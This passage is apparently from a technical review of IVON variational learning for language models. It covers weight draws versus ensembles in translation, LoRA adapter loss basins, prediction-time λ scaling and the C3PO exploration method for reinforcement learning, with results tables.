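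On English-to-German translation, the draws achieved 77% of the ensemble's gain over the mean weights with a quarter of the training. On the other tasks, the draws and the ensemble differed little. Drawing weights did not slow decoding. On the restaurant descriptions, decoding took 5,880 seconds with pooled draws and 6,226 with the mean weights. On news summaries, however, AdamW had a better ROUGE-1 score than any of the IVON results.

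The draws lose their advantage when the translation models are trained from scratch. These models have 39 to 261 million weights, and IVON learns a Gaussian over all the weights. The table gives BLEU scores for pooled texts at 1,600 comparisons. Beam search keeps the most probable partial texts at each step instead of sampling.

| Task | Texts from | Mean weights | 4 draws | 4 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
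| German to English (IWSLT14) | Sampling | 34.53 | 34.59 | 36.03 |
| | Beam search | 36.07 | 35.78 | 38.30 |
| English to German (WMT14) | Sampling | 24.30 | 24.31 | 24.70 |
| | Beam search | 27.53 | 27.52 | 28.99 |
| English to Bemba | Sampling | 18.63 | 18.58 | 19.71 |
| | Beam search | 19.70 | 19.46 | 21.28 |

Four weight draws do no better than generating more texts with the mean weights, while four independent networks improve BLEU by 0.4 to 2.2 points. With beam search, averaging the ensemble's token predictions does slightly better still on German to English, with a BLEU score of 38.56.

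The similarity scores can also indicate when a model should decline to answer. If the texts have little in common, the chosen one is less likely to be good. This worked even with a single set of weights when the texts were sampled. With beam search, a single set failed completely and ensembles did best.

### Whether fine-tuned members share a basin

Daheim and colleagues suggest two reasons why draws compare well with ensembles after fine-tuning. The adapters have far fewer weights, which may make their variances easier to learn. The ensemble members may also end in the same basin, so that separate training runs add little. Their paper cites earlier research for the second explanation but does not measure the loss barriers between its own runs. The explanation agrees with the results of Neyshabur and colleagues, who found no barrier between image networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained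 weights.

A November 2026 study shows that shared training does reduce disagreement. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models that read individual characters. They copied each model partway through training, and the copies continued on the same remaining data in different orders. Disagreement here means the gain in log loss from averaging the models' scores. Compared with fully independent runs, the copies lost about

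0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

of this disagreement. Sharing half of the training removes 63% of it, and sharing 90% would remove 82%. Copies that shared 62.5% of their training would keep about 30%, and pairs of adapters trained from that point disagreed only a quarter to a half as much as those copies. The exact percentages may not apply to Gemma, whose adapters learned new tasks.

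Low disagreement doesn't prove that the members share a basin. Dold and colleagues found clear loss barriers along straight lines between independently trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, so these adapters are in different basins by the straight-line definition used here. Curved paths between the same adapters had lower barriers.

But the barriers may come partly from how LoRA represents the correction. Suppose A and B are single numbers. The adapters (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have the product 1, so they make the same change to the model. Halfway between them, A and B are both 0, and the change disappears. Interpolating between the products instead would keep the value at 1. Barriers between adapters therefore do not establish barriers between the fine-tuned models. The evidence that fine-tuned members disagree less is stronger than the evidence that they share a basin.

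Weights in the same basin can still give usefully different predictions. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, report that many small random changes to a large pretrained model improve it on particular tasks, while improvements like these are very rare around small models. They sample many changes, keep the best ones and take a majority vote among the resulting models. This was competitive with standard methods of further training, but ordinary draws from q do not include this selection.

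The width of the Gaussian may also partly explain why the draws helped less after training from scratch than after fine-tuning, as draws from a narrow Gaussian can be too similar to add much. Daheim and colleagues found that the draws produced more varied texts after fine-tuning than after training from scratch, and that more varied texts went with better results. Widening the Gaussian of a model trained from scratch increased the variety and could improve its translations.

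Pretraining several models separately would preserve the disagreement between them, but it would take a lot of compute. In most comparisons by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, an ensemble had a higher loss than one larger model with the same total number of weights, although the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. People can also combine existing models from different developers. Daheim and colleagues raised BLEU on a translation task from 24.59 for the average single model to 29.12 by pooling texts from three such models. Together, the three models generated three times as many texts as one model did, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

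### Changing λ at prediction time

After training with IVON, one can widen or narrow the whole Gaussian by changing λ while keeping the learned means m and curvatures h. Training with the new λ would have produced a different Gaussian, because m and h would also have changed.

Daheim and colleagues lowered λ to get more varied texts from the translation models they had trained from scratch. This also made the similarity scores from beam search more useful for deciding when to decline an answer. For Gemma, they raised λ from 10 million during training to 1 billion for prediction, because this worked better. The draws that nearly matched an ensemble therefore came from a Gaussian ten times narrower than the learned one, with σ falling from 0.018 to 0.0018 at the starting curvature. With 206,122 English–German training examples, the temperature N/λ falls from 0.02 to 0.0002.

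In the Llama-2 tests, Cong and colleagues multiplied the variances by factors between 0 and 1. Wider Gaussians generally had a lower NLL but made more errors. With Llama-3.2, they trained on science questions and tested on college-level questions in five subjects. Accuracy was 41.8% for draws at the original λ, 42.9% for draws at five times that λ, and 42.4% for the mean weights. The standard errors for single subjects were mostly between 0.5 and 2 points, so these differences may be noise. All three had a calibration error of 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.34 for AdamW, so most of the improvement in calibration came from training with IVON.

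### Many attempts at a maths problem

Draws can also add variety when a model attempts a problem many times. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and took a majority vote over 32 attempts at each problem. The model solved 66.87% of the problems when trained with AdamW, 68.31% with IVON's mean weights, and 68.69% with four IVON draws making eight attempts each. The gain from draws over the mean weights is 0.38 points, or five of the 1,319 test problems, well within the sampling error.

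The benefit increased with more attempts. Cong and colleagues report an improvement of 3.7 points, presumably over AdamW, with 512 attempts from 64 draws. This improvement required pruning, perhaps because random changes to the most uncertain weights can damage the model. On a code-writing benchmark, draws did not consistently improve on the mean weights.

### Weight draws for exploration

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. A common method, GRPO, generates a group of solutions for each problem and gives every solution a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. It then computes each solution's advantage:

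advantage = (r − group mean)/group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

More varied solutions make such groups less common. People usually increase variety by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely but never changes how tokens rank by probability. A token with a probability of 0.7 stays ahead of one with 0.3 at every temperature, but a change to the weights can reverse their order.

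*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, published in August 2026, therefore generates solutions with weights drawn from an IVON Gaussian over the whole model. The best version, C3PO, draws four sets of weights for each training step, uses each set to generate four of a problem's 16 solutions, and computes the advantages over all 16. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for two models with seven billion weights each.

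| Training method | Olmo-3 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.0% | 32.7% |
| GRPO with AdamW | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| IVON, one draw per step | 42.7% | 46.2% |
| C3PO, four draws per step | 44.0% | 46.9% |

With Qwen2.5-Math, one draw per step gives about half of C3PO's gain, so the change of optimiser may explain part of that gain. With Olmo-3, one draw gives no gain. When the Olmo-3 experiment was repeated with three random seeds, C3PO scored an average of 0.89 points higher than GRPO and was ahead with every seed.

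Accuracy depended heavily on the width of the Gaussian. On Olmo-3, C3PO reached 44.0% with λ at 1 billion and 41.4% at 10 billion, but its accuracy fell to zero at 100 million. Using one fixed width for all the weights, with the same overall amount of noise, gave 42.1%, which is below GRPO, so the differences in width between weights seem to matter. However, starting from the curvatures learned during earlier fine-tuning made no clear difference, probably because more than 92% of them were still within 10% of their initial value.

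C3PO uses weight draws to help the model find solutions to learn from, and does not average their predictions. Training was unstable when C3PO drew new weights for every solution and always chose the most probable token, so it combines weight draws with ordinary token sampling. C3PO needs less than 1% more computation than GRPO, but each step takes about 1.5 times as long because current software handles several sets of weights inefficiently.
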